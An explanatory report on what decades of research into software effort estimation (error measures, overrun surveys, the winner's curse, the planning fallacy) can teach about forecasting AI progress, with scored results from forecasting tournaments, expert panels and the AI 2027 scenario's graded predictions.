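# Calibration lessons from software effort estimation for forecasting AI progress

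## What is estimated and how errors are scored

Software effort estimation means predicting how many working hours a piece of software will take to build. Companies do it before they set a price, hire people or promise a delivery date, and they learn the actual hours within weeks or months. AI forecasting means predicting what artificial intelligence will be able to do, and when. A forecaster may name the year in which machines will outperform people at every task, the score that the best model will reach on a certain test by next December, or the probability that some event happens before 2030. Some of these forecasts can be checked within months, but others may take decades. If an event never happens, there is no actual date to compare with the predicted one.

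Researchers have studied software estimates since the 1970s and have documented in detail how people misjudge future work. AI forecasters have no comparable record yet. Applying lessons from software estimation to AI forecasting requires knowing what people estimate in each field and how they score errors.

### Who studied software estimates

Barry Boehm, an American software engineer, worked on formulas for estimating effort. His Constructive Cost Model, or COCOMO, computes effort from project attributes such as the capability of the analysts and the experience of the programmers. *ACEM* (2026), which proposes a cost model for AI agents that write software, describes COCOMO as the most widely adopted model of its kind. Magne Jørgensen and colleagues at the Simula Research Laboratory in Norway paid more attention to the people who make estimates. Martin Shepperd, a British researcher, studied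 both formulas and human estimators. *A Systematic Review of Software Development Cost Estimation Studies*, by Jørgensen and Shepperd, identified 304 papers in 76 journals.

Most companies relied on judgement to estimate effort, although most of the research concerned formulas. Jørgensen's *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* reports a 2002 search of four leading journals, in which only 17 of 100 papers on estimation dealt with expert judgement. Yet at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, 83 percent of estimators relied mainly on informal comparison with earlier jobs, and 7 percent on models. Among Dutch organisations that made estimates, 62 percent used intuition and experience and 16 percent used formal models. Jørgensen found no survey in which most estimates came from a model. His later InfoQ article, *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development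 Effort Estimation*, still called expert judgement the dominant method. Organisations preferred judgement partly because they dislike models they do not fully understand and because judgement takes less work. Researchers had also produced no substantial evidence that models did better.

### One word, several numbers

The effort a project will take is uncertain, and an "estimate" of it can mean the most likely number of hours or the median, which the project is as likely to exceed as not. A manager may use the word for a budget with a safety margin, and a salesperson may use it for a bid low enough to win the contract. In *Software Effort Estimation Terminology*, Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold found that textbooks and research papers often leave the meaning unspecified.

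Developers also leave open what kind of figure their estimates are. For *Communication of software cost estimates*, Jørgensen paid 423 developers to estimate four tasks and then had them choose the description closest to what they had meant. For 37 percent, the estimate was the time they would need if few or no problems came up. Another 27 percent meant the most likely effort, 9 percent a figure they were unlikely to exceed, and only 5 percent the median. The remaining 22 percent could not say or meant something else. Some developers may have settled on a meaning only when the questionnaire asked for one, so the ambiguity may be greater than these figures suggest. In a separate study, 42 companies estimated the same two systems without being told what kind of figure to give. For the more complex system, 36 percent of the companies put the chance of exceeding their own estimate above 80 percent,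 and 13 percent put it at 40 percent or less.

How much these meanings differ depends on the distribution of possible outcomes, which for working time is skewed toward long durations. A task can't take less than zero hours, but there is almost no limit on how long it can take. Delays also cause further delays. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018), in *Time Predictions*, compare this to running on a windy track, where a runner loses more time to the headwind than the tailwind gives back, because the slow stretch lasts longer.

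The lognormal distribution is the usual way to describe such a shape. It is a bell curve over the logarithm of hours, so a project is as likely to need more than twice the median time as less than half of it. On an ordinary scale of hours, the curve rises quickly and then trails off in a long tail to the right. Jørgensen, in *Measurement of Software Development Effort Estimation Bias*, works through a hypothetical lognormal project with a most likely effort of 162 hours, a median of 209 and a mean of 236. The table adds a cautious budget from the same curve and gives the overrun (actual effort minus estimated effort, as a share of the estimate) for each figure if the project took 209 hours.

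| What "estimate" means | Hours | Chance of taking longer | Overrun if the project takes 209 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely effort | 162 | about 70% | 29% |
| Median | 209 | 50% | 0% |
| Mean | 236 | about 40% | −11% |
| Budget with an 85% chance of sufficing | about 350 | 15% | −40% |

All four estimators have the same information about the project, and none has made a mistake. A survey that pooled their answers would still report a mix of overruns and underruns, and the average would depend on how many estimators of each kind replied. For this reason, Jørgensen doubts in *A Critique of How We Measure and Interpret the Accuracy* that surveys of estimation accuracy, including the Simula group's own, are very useful. His doubt also applies to the average overruns in the next section.

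AI forecasts have the same ambiguity about what is being estimated, with a wider spread. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review drafted largely by language models, compares two medians from one 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Both dates circulate as forecasts of advanced AI. A single date can also be either a forecaster's most likely year or their median, which is later if the distribution has a long right tail.

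### Scoring a number of hours

Overrun keeps its sign, so it shows bias, the tendency to miss in one direction, but not accuracy. Someone who estimates one project 10 percent too high and the next 10 percent too low has an average bias of zero but an average error of 10 percent. To measure accuracy, researchers drop the sign. Their most common measure has been the magnitude of relative error, the size of the miss divided by the actual effort. Balanced relative error divides the miss by the smaller of the estimate and the actual effort. The next table applies these measures, and the logarithm of the ratio of actual to estimated effort, to an estimate of 1,000 hours.

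| Actual hours | Overrun | Magnitude of relative error | Balanced relative error | Log of actual/estimate (base 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | −50% | 100% | 100% | −1.0 |
| 590 | −41% | 69% | 69% | −0.8 |
| 2,000 | 100% | 50% | 100% | 1.0 |
| 3,000 | 200% | 67% | 200% | 1.6 |

The rows for 590 and 3,000 hours come from Jørgensen's critique. By magnitude of relative error, a project that took three times its estimate counts as slightly better estimated than one that came in 41 percent below its estimate, a ranking few managers would agree with. This happens because the measure divides the error by actual effort, so a low estimate can never score worse than 100 percent, while a high one can score any amount. Estimators can therefore improve their average score by aiming low. Jørgensen, Halkjelsvik and Liestøl showed in *When should we (not) use the mean magnitude of relative error (MMRE)*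 that the average of this measure suits estimates of the most likely effort but not of the median. For the hypothetical project above, an estimate of 162 hours gets the best average score, even though the project will exceed it about seven times in ten.

Even so, Kitchenham, Pickard and colleagues (2001) observed that almost the whole field relied on it. Many researchers also adopted a rule that a good model has an average relative error of at most 20 percent. Jørgensen checked the publication that others cited for the rule and found no evidence there for the figure.

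Measures of bias have a similar weakness. Jørgensen simulated 10,000 runs of the project whose most likely, median and mean efforts are 162, 209 and 236 hours, and divided each error by the actual hours, as many studies do. A perfect estimate of the mean then appeared as a 28 percent underrun, and a perfect estimate of the most likely effort as a 12 percent overrun. An estimate of about 185 hours, which matches none of the three values, would have given an average error of zero. This report divides by the estimate instead, which gives an average of zero for a perfect estimate of the mean. But a perfect estimate of the most likely effort on that project will still show an average overrun of 46 percent.

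The logarithm in the last column avoids the lopsidedness. A task that takes twice as long as estimated scores +1 and one that takes half as long scores −1, so the two cancel. If errors follow a lognormal distribution, these scores follow a bell curve, and a perfect estimate of the median has a median score of zero. *When Does Combining Software-Effort Estimates Help?* (2026) also uses logarithms, scoring every method by the absolute difference between the logarithms of estimated and actual effort. With bias removed, the best single method had an average error of 0.24 on one collection of projects and 0.74 on another. If these are natural logarithms, the estimates were typically off by factors of about 1.3 and 2.1.

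Ratios suit AI forecasts for much the same reason. If a forecaster said in 2010 that a milestone was 20 years away and it came in 2020, the forecast was wrong by a factor of two. An 80-year forecast that also missed by ten years would be wrong by only about an eighth. Many of the quantities that AI forecasters follow, such as computing power and the length of task a model can complete, also grow by doublings, so a forecast that is wrong by a factor of two is one doubling early or late. Test scores stop at 100 percent, so it makes more sense to compare the remaining errors. A rise from 98 to 99 percent then counts as halving the error rate.

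### Scoring a probability

Many forecasts are probabilities. A single outcome cannot prove a 70 percent forecast wrong, but a collection of outcomes can come close. For ranges, the simplest score is the hit rate, the share of ranges that contain the actual value. If a developer gives 20 ranges, each with a stated 90 percent chance of containing the actual hours, about 18 should do so. If only 12 do, the hit rate is 60 percent and the ranges were too narrow. A developer could get a perfect hit rate by always giving a range of one hour to a million, so the width of the ranges matters too.

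Forecasters mostly use two scores for yes-or-no events, and lower is better in both. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 80 percent scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so the same forecast scores 0.22 or 1.61. The two scores differ most on confident mistakes. If an event given a 99 percent chance does not happen, the Brier score is 0.98, close to its maximum of 1, while the logarithmic score is 4.6 and would be infinite for a forecast of 100 percent.

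Both are proper scores, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating an honest probability. If a forecaster believes an event has a 70 percent chance, saying 70 percent gives an expected Brier score of 0.21, and exaggerating to 90 percent worsens it to 0.25. The average relative error lacks this property when estimators are trying to give medians.

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen, and a forecaster can have it without knowing much. Suppose the answer to 50 of 100 questions turns out to be yes. Anna said 50 percent every time. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't separate likely events from unlikely ones, and her Brier score is 0.25. Boris said 90 percent for half of the questions and 10 percent for the other half, and the events happened in 45 and 5 cases. He is just as well calibrated, and his Brier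 score is 0.09. Clara sorted the questions as Boris did but answered 100 and 0 percent. She is overconfident, yet her Brier score of 0.10 is only slightly worse than his. Her logarithmic score is infinite because she was certain and wrong on 10 questions.

Estimates in hours can be separated in a similar way. Hannay, in *Better Software Effort Estimation*, takes a skill score from general forecasting research and splits it into three parts: the squared correlation between estimates and outcomes, minus a penalty for estimates that spread too widely or too narrowly, minus a penalty for an average that is too high or too low. Giving the average outcome every time scores zero. Suppose an estimator's figures are always exactly half the actual hours, on projects that average 200 hours with a standard deviation of 100. The correlation is perfect and contributes 1. The penalties are 0.25 and 1, so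 the total is −0.25, worse than repeating the average. Doubling every estimate would remove this estimator's errors entirely, whereas no such correction exists for an estimator whose figures are unrelated to the outcomes.

None of these scores measures skill directly. In *Analyzing and interpreting software development cost estimation error* (2025), Jørgensen lists other factors that affect the measured error, including uncertainty that no estimator could remove and a measure that doesn't match the type of estimate. Another is selection, because a company that underestimates is more likely to win the contract, so the projects that get built are not a fair sample.

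### Where the two problems differ

Developers often estimate work that they or their colleagues will do, so they have some control over whether the estimate turns out to be accurate. Jørgensen describes a provider who estimates a project at 1,000 hours, sees that the figure was far too low, and saves time on robustness and ease of maintenance, which makes the estimate look accurate. One company rewarded project leaders for accurate estimates, and they began to estimate high and spend the spare hours polishing the product. Productivity fell. An AI forecaster usually predicts what thousands of other people will do and cannot change their work to match the forecast. Forecasts can still have some influence, since, as Sarma and colleagues point out, optimistic ones attract money and talent and may speed up development, but this happens across an entire industry and the forecaster cannot steer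 it.

The number of cases differs even more. A developer may estimate dozens of tasks in a year, enough to learn that they usually take 50% longer than expected and to adjust for it. Human-level general AI would arrive only once, so nobody has a track record of forecasting it, and Sarma and colleagues warn that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not transfer to long, vague ones. Forecasters do have a growing number of resolved questions about nearer events, such as scores on particular tests, but these questions are not independent. One unexpected advance in training methods can push twenty of them the same way in the same month, and forecasters then learn little more from twenty misses than from one.

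The software estimator also learns the outcome soon, while the reasoning behind the estimate is still fresh. A forecast for 2047 cannot be checked that quickly, but there is partial evidence in the meantime, as with a project that is still running. If someone said in 2020 that a milestone was four years away and it has not come by the end of 2026, the forecast was too short by a factor of at least 1.5, though the full error is not yet known.

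Conditions in software were fairly steady for a long time. The InfoQ article reports that neither the accuracy of estimates nor the methods had changed much since the 1980s, so old projects remained a usable guide to new ones, at least within one company. In AI, even the tests used to measure progress become less useful over time. Sarma and colleagues give the example of MMLU, a test of knowledge across 57 subjects. OpenAI's language model GPT-3 scored about 43 percent when the test appeared in 2020, and its GPT-4 reached 86.4 percent in 2023, near the level of human experts. After that, so many models scored in the high eighties that the test could barely distinguish them. Conditions in software may be becoming less steady too, now that AI tools are changing how long programming takes.

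## Why software projects overrun their estimates

### How large the overruns are

Most software projects take more work than estimated. In *A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation*, Moløkken and Jørgensen compared ten surveys from 1984 to 2002. They concluded that 60 to 80 percent of projects finish over budget, behind schedule or both, and that the average overrun in effort or cost is probably 30 to 40 percent. Three of the surveys, two from the United States and one from Canada, found an average of 33 or 34 percent. However, none of the ten surveys had a procedure for random sampling. Where the response rate is known, it was at most about half, and managers who report on their own projects may play down the overruns.

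A better-known and much larger figure comes from the Standish Group, an American consultancy, whose first Chaos Report in 1994 put the average cost overrun at 89 percent. Some sources give the result as 189 percent. In *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, Jørgensen and Moløkken found that Standish had described it both as a cost of 189 percent of the estimate and as an overrun of 189 percent. When they recalculated the average from Standish's breakdown, they got about 89 percent.

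Even 89 percent is well over twice what the other surveys found, and Jørgensen and Moløkken looked for reasons. Standish had left successful projects out of the average, but these made up only 16 percent of the total, too few to explain the gap. Its questionnaire seems to have had no category for projects that came in under budget. Standish had also asked executives to "share failure stories", which would tend to bring in bad projects. When Jørgensen and Moløkken asked how it chose its projects, Standish replied that telling them would be like giving away its business for free.

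Standish's own average overrun then fell from 189 percent in 1994 to 142 percent in 1996, 69 percent in 1998 and 43 percent in 2002. Its founder, Jim Johnson, was worried enough by the first drop to hold back the 1996 survey, as InfoQ reported, and later pointed to changes in the software industry during those years. Jørgensen, writing in IEEE Software, thought it more likely that Standish had moved from a sample full of problem projects to a more representative one. His explanation fits better, because the other surveys had found overruns of about a third well before 1994. In the meantime, the inflated figure misled a report on one project, which concluded that costing about two and a half times the estimate was not so bad compared with an industry average of 189 percent.

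A few extreme overruns can also pull the average well above the overrun of a typical project. In *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overrun*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022) studied 5,392 IT projects and found that overruns follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are far more common than under a bell curve. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen instead report the median overrun, which was about 20 percent for software projects of at least 100 hours. They found no general tendency to overrun across software work of all sizes, because most of their data came from small tasks, which developers estimated without bias or even overestimated.

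### Small tasks and large ones

Studies often find that small tasks come in under their estimates and large ones over them, but some researchers find the reverse. Shape of Code's *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (2024), a blog post on datasets of short in-house tasks, reports that developers tend to underestimate short tasks and overestimate long ones. The same data can show either pattern, depending on how the analyst measures size.

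Whether large tasks seem to overrun more than small ones can depend on how size is measured. Suppose a hundred developers each estimate the same task at 100 hours, and the actual times vary by luck. If an analyst sorts the results by actual hours, the "large" tasks will have overrun and the "small" ones will not, although everyone did the same task. If instead the task always takes 100 hours and the estimates vary, sorting by estimate makes the "large" tasks look overestimated and the "small" ones underestimated. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen compared 13 studies and found that all seven that measured size by actual time or cost reported more underestimation for larger tasks. The studies that measured it by the estimate or the budget found little or none.

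An experimenter can avoid the problem by fixing the task's size in advance. In one experiment, people predicted how long they would need to count stacks of paper, and were more optimistic about the taller stacks. So the effect of size seems to be real, at least for small jobs, but nobody knows how much it contributes to overruns on large projects.

### The planning fallacy

The best-known explanation of overruns is the planning fallacy, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979. It is the tendency to expect one's own task to go faster than similar past tasks did. In their account, people planning a task imagine the steps needed to finish it and pay little attention to how long such tasks have usually taken, even when they know.

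Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross tested the idea on students in experiments published in 1994. In one, 37 psychology students predicted when they would finish their honours theses. On average they expected to need 34 days, or 49 if everything went as badly as it could, but they took 55. Only about 30 percent finished by the date they had predicted. Asking students to remember earlier assignments did little to reduce their optimism, but students who also had to describe how those experiences applied to the current assignment made roughly realistic predictions. The students were mostly optimistic only about their own work, and people tended to overestimate how long somebody else would take.

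Wanting to be fast makes the bias worse. In an origami experiment that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, people who could earn money by being among the quickest folders predicted shorter times than an unpaid group, but they folded no faster.

These experiments show that the bias exists, but not that it is universal. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen reviewed time predictions in many fields and found about as much overestimation as underestimation. People tended to be unbiased about everyday tasks in laboratories, though such tasks are short and little can go wrong with them. Incentives can also reverse the error. Restaurant staff tend to overstate how long customers will wait for a table, because customers get angry if they wait longer than they were told.

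### The lowest bid wins

A company with unbiased estimates can still overrun on most of the contracts it wins. Suppose five companies bid for a project that would take any of them 1,000 hours, and the client chooses the lowest estimate. The errors in the estimates are random and lognormal, with a standard deviation of 0.3 in natural logarithms. About two thirds of such estimates lie between 740 and 1,350 hours, and an estimate is as likely to be too high as too low.

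Five companies bid on a job that takes 1,000 hours, and their estimates vary randomly around that figure with a standard deviation of 0.3 in logarithms. The lowest of five random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations below the middle, so the lowest bid is on average 1.16 × 0.3 = 0.35 below the truth in logarithms, or about 705 hours. The winner then works 1,000 hours and overruns by about 42 percent, although none of the five companies was optimistic. Economists call this the winner's curse. It gets worse with more bidders or less certain estimates.

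| Bidders | Typical overrun of the winner, error 0.3 | Typical overrun of the winner, error 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 18% | 40% |
| 5 | 42% | 101% |
| 10 | 59% | 152% |

A lognormal error of 0.6 is plausible. Shape of Code reports that 68 percent of task estimates fall within a factor of two of the actual time and 95 percent within a factor of four, which matches an error of about 0.7.

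In *The Influence of Selection Bias on Effort Overruns in Software Development* (2013), Jørgensen had software professionals estimate a set of tasks and then complete them, so that he could see what would have happened if a client had picked the lowest estimates. This selection could explain much of the overrun. Few of the software providers he questioned were aware of the effect.

A field study provides similar evidence. Jørgensen's *How to Avoid Selecting Providers with Bids Based on Over-Optimistic Cost Estimates* describes how 35 companies made fixed-price bids for one project and researchers hired four of them to build the same system. The researchers chose three partly or largely on price, and these overran by 130 to 174 percent. They chose the fourth mainly for its competence, at more than seven times the price of the cheapest of the four, and it overran by 15 percent. Four companies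 are a small sample, and the fourth may have done better because it was more skilled. The highest bid was almost 30 times the lowest, and according to Jørgensen's *The "Magic Step" of Judgment-Based Software Effort Estimation*, the companies with the least relevant experience typically bid lowest.

Low bids do not always come from error, though. In another trial that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe, seven companies bid for a project, and the lowest time estimate was only 18 percent of the median. The company that gave it turned out to be the most competent of the seven and finished on time, using the hours it had predicted.

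Bidders could protect themselves by adding a margin. If all five companies in the example raised their bids by 42 percent, the same company would still win and would have enough hours on average. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen suggest a margin of only about 15 percent for typical software projects with five to ten bidders. A smaller margin makes sense if clients don't always take the lowest bid and if some low bids reflect real efficiency.

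### Regression to the mean

The winner's curse is a case of regression to the mean. An extreme result is usually due partly to luck, and the same luck is unlikely to recur, so the next result tends to be closer to average. Suppose the winning company in the example, which first estimated 705 hours, estimated the project again from scratch. The expected value of its second estimate is close to 1,000 hours, even if the company is no more careful than before, because the new error is unrelated to the old one. The highest bidder's second estimate would come down for the same reason.

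Francis Galton described the effect in the nineteenth century, when he noticed that the children of very tall parents are on average shorter than their parents. The parents of very tall children are also on average shorter than their children, which a force pushing everyone toward the average could not explain.

An extreme value falls back further toward the average when more of it is due to luck. Suppose now that the five companies also differ in efficiency. They typically need 1,000 hours, with a spread of 0.3 in logarithms, the same as the spread of their errors. The bids then vary more than before, and the lowest is typically about 610 hours. Half of its distance from the average, in logarithms, comes from efficiency and half from error, so the winner will need about 780 hours and overrun its bid by 28 percent. Hiring this company still saves the client about 22 percent compared with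 an average bidder, but the bid implied a saving of 39 percent.

If a company sends the team with last year's worst overrun on an estimation course, the team will probably do better this year even if the course was useless, and managers can easily credit the course for the improvement.

### Estimates that become promises

Estimates also change before they become commitments to customers. Matsubara, Steinmacher and colleagues (2021), in *Buying time in software development*, spent 38 days observing two teams at a Brazilian company that builds software for telecommunications firms. They then interviewed members of those teams and a third team, and one professional at each of four other companies. Developers gave their own estimates first, and the team then agreed on a figure that its leader turned into a commitment to the customer. Developers sometimes changed their estimates if colleagues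 strongly disagreed or if the leader thought the figure would be hard to defend to others. When they did, the new estimate was always more optimistic.

The same professionals also padded their estimates with more hours than they believed a task needed. They used the extra time as a buffer, for other tasks, or to improve product quality. So a commitment can inflate an estimate as well as shrink it. The study was not designed to measure which effect is larger. A client who names a budget can lower the estimate without openly pressing for a lower one, because the number works as an anchor.

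Some estimates are low because people lie. In a survey of IT professionals that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite, 66 percent said they had lied about cost or time predictions. In another, respondents said that deliberate distortion was rare but that managers often demanded estimates that were too low. Neither survey had a large sample.

Public construction offers a cleaner comparison, because governments often keep several estimates of the same project. Norwegian researchers compared the costs of 31 large road projects with the budgets set when work began and found an average overrun of zero. But the same roads cost 53 percent more than the early estimates parliament saw when it decided whether to build. A low estimate at that stage could get a road approved. Planners also knew less then, so incentives don't explain all of the 53 percent.

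### Work added or forgotten

When researchers ask software companies why projects overran, the companies usually cite frequent change requests, poor specifications, overlooked tasks and unexpected complexity. Jørgensen points out that these surveys mostly reflect the provider's side and the most direct causes. For example, a company is unlikely to write that it won the contract because its estimate was too low. Moløkken and Jørgensen also suspected that managers blame customers too readily.

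Added work still causes some overruns. According to *How Common Is Cost Overrun and Cost Growth?*, which covers projects of all kinds, when a project has a large overrun, its design has almost always changed since planners costed it. The overrun is then the difference between the estimate for one product and the cost of another. Some of the extra spending may be worthwhile, and the original estimator could not have known about it. Teams can also cut work to stay within an estimate, as described earlier. Moløkken-Østvold (2004) found that flexible development methods, which let a team adjust the product as it goes, may reduce overruns, and some of that reduction may come from such cuts.

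The bidding study with 35 companies gives a rough test of whether estimates are low because estimators forget some of the work. The 17 companies that learned more about the project in a preliminary phase bid on average 70 percent higher than the others. Companies that had built similar systems bid about 60 percent higher than those that had not. Companies that know more about a job apparently notice more of the work it requires.

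Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that when a client removes part of a project and asks for a new estimate, the new one tends to be more optimistic than the original, so cutting work does not necessarily fix a bad estimate.

### How much is optimism

Nobody has measured exactly how much each cause contributes to the average overrun, but the calculations suggest that several of them could each account for most of it. Competition among five unbiased bidders is enough to produce an overrun of 42 percent, which is more than the surveys' average. In the hypothetical project described earlier, a perfect estimate of the most likely effort still led to an average overrun of 46 percent because working time is skewed. Psychological optimism is therefore not needed to explain an overrun of 30 to 40 percent, although the experiments with students show that it exists.

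Projects that never went out to bid could help isolate the effect of bidding. Jørgensen's slides *How to avoid disappointments in software projects (and life)* state that in-house projects have on average no overrun, and conclude that clients cause much of the problem by the way they choose providers. This conclusion may be too strong, because in-house work includes many small tasks, which developers tend not to underestimate, and the median overrun of 20 percent for larger projects still needs an explanation. Selection also affects in-house projects. A manager who has ten ideas and money for three will prefer the ones that look cheap, and some of them look cheap only because someone underestimated them. Selection and incentives probably explain more of the overrun where companies compete on price, while optimism and forgotten work probably explain more of it in large projects that a company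 builds for itself.

Some of these causes could also affect AI forecasters. The planning fallacy concerns predictions about one's own work, so it could affect a laboratory's staff when they estimate when their next system will be ready. An outside forecaster predicting other people's work is closer to the observers in the student experiments, who were not overly optimistic.

Incentives can also affect AI forecasts. An executive raising money has a reason to name an early date, much like a company bidding for a contract. An academic who fears looking foolish may have a reason to name a late one. As in software projects, the scope can also change. People may redefine a milestone such as "human-level AI" while they wait for it, which can make a forecast look wrong.

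Attention can favor inaccurate forecasters. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an economist who visited a company that sold jeans for $250, concluded that people had a lot of money to spend, and correctly predicted unusually high inflation. The prediction made him famous, but afterwards he was among the least accurate forecasters. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen report that this is typical of people who become known for predicting a large change, because those who react strongly to a single sign will occasionally be right in a dramatic way.

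Suppose a milestone is 20 years away, and five unbiased forecasters estimate the time with the same error of 0.3 as the bidders. The shortest forecast will typically be about 14 years and the longest about 28. A newspaper that prints only the most exciting forecast will make the field look too optimistic, or too cautious if it prints only the most sceptical.

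## Which way forecasts of AI progress have missed

Software estimators tend to underestimate the work in large projects, so the projects finish late. AI forecasters with the same bias would expect milestones too early, and some founders of the field did when predicting the results of their own research. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, an overrun of 290 percent. Simon also wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

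Recent forecasts of AI progress have been both too low and too high. Panels of experts and superforecasters have mostly underestimated how well AI would do on tests. Some people who expected AI to transform the world within a few years overestimated its progress. Forecasts of AI companies' revenue have been too low, even those made by enthusiasts.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), held in 2022, had 169 participants, some of them superforecasters and the rest domain experts. They debated and answered 172 questions on subjects that included AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had known outcomes, and the organisers scored the forecasts in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Four of the questions concerned AI tests. The table shows the probability each group gave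 to what happened.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (general knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

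Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off on every question. For the Olympiad, the superforecasters' 2.3 percent gets a Brier score of 0.95 and the experts' 8.6 percent gets 0.84. A forecast of 50 percent would have scored 0.25. The two groups look almost equally bad on the Brier score. Their logarithmic scores, 3.8 and 2.5, differ more clearly because the experts had given the outcome almost four times as much probability.

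These results are less surprising if the four events are closely linked. If they were independent, the chance of all four would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' probabilities and 1 in 500 by the experts'. But better language models helped with all four tests. If the events were as closely linked as possible, the chance of all four would equal that of the least likely one, which was 2.3 percent for the superforecasters and 8.6 percent for the experts. The true chance is somewhere in between, so the forecasts should count as fewer than four separate mistakes.

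The same tournament's forecasts of climate technology erred in the opposite direction. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and domain experts expected $3.50. It cost $7.50. If these forecasts had been project budgets, the overruns would have been 67 and 114 percent, respectively. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year. The superforecasters had expected 32 times as much, and the experts 60 times.

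The domain experts expected more change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate. This made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate, and the two groups were nearly equally accurate overall. The gap between the most and least accurate groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. A sample of educated members of the public did far worse, at 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

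Even so, individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions asked about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. The no-change rule would have been badly wrong on the AI tests, so its good average must come from other questions. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that the median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend rule.

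The institute also checked whether participants' short-run accuracy was related to their estimates of the risk of a catastrophe by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero, so the resolved questions don't support either the worried forecasters or the unworried ones. This is a weak test, though, because many of the 38 outcomes were easy to guess, and a noisy measure of skill could hide a real link. More of the questions will resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists, which superforecasters gave a 1 percent chance and domain experts 9 percent.

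### A monthly panel

The tournament took place just before the release of ChatGPT, so its participants might have done better a year or two later. Since the summer of 2025, the same institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has surveyed AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters every month, and it compares their answers with the general public's. The forecasters give medians and other points of their distributions, and the institute sometimes repeats a question to see how opinions change.

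The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a survey run from 20 November to 20 December 2025. The median expert expected the best model to solve 14 percent of LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems, in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent, matching the forecast for the end of 2030.

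A reader of the institute's post objected that this looked more dramatic than it was. The relevant set had only 15 problems, so 33 percent means five of them. Four earlier models had solved one problem each, three different ones in total, so GPT-5.2 added two. The question also counted the best score, so a low score on one set of problems could not offset a high score on another. With so few problems, a forecast could easily miss by ten percentage points through luck. Still, the median forecast of 14 percent amounts to about two problems in 15, and a year was a long time to allow for solving two.

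In spring 2026, LEAP asked for forecasts of the longest 80 percent time horizon any AI model would have by the end of the year. This horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds 80 percent of the time. METR, an American organisation that tests AI models, measures it mostly on software tasks. The longest horizon was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had a horizon of 3.1 hours. That was already above the public's year-end forecast and close to those of the other two groups.

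*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) put METR's longest 50 percent horizon for public models at up to 27 hours, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The 80 percent horizon, which is always shorter, would have reached about 10 hours by 20 November if it had grown at the same rate from its 8 May level. That is roughly three times what the panel expected for the end of the year, though the estimate is rough because METR has moved to a new and harder set of tasks.

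### Forecasters who expected more

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, an American forecasting group, published AI 2027, a scenario in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027 and quickly become far more capable than people. In February 2026, the group graded the scenario's figures for 2025 and found that, on average, the quantities had moved at about 65 percent of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, 2026).

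At 65 percent of the predicted pace, everything takes 1/0.65, or 1.54, times as long. That is an overrun of 54 percent, worse than the 30 to 40 percent typical in the software surveys. The group got the 65 percent figure by averaging over categories such as compute (the computing power used for AI), revenue and time horizons. Across the 15 individual predictions, the mean pace was 75 percent and the median 84 percent, or overruns of 33 and 19 percent. The group trusts these figures less because seven of the 15 predictions concerned compute.

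The individual results varied widely:

| Quantity | AI 2027's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of real software fixes | 85% by mid-2025, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| OpenAI's valuation of $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| 80% time horizon on coding | Two versions of the forecast | 104% or 66% of the predicted pace |

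The time horizon forecast has two grades because the group originally published a graph with an error. Progress was slightly faster than a central path from the group's forecasting model, but much slower than the path on the faulty graph. A reader who remembered only the graph would conclude that the forecast had been far too fast.

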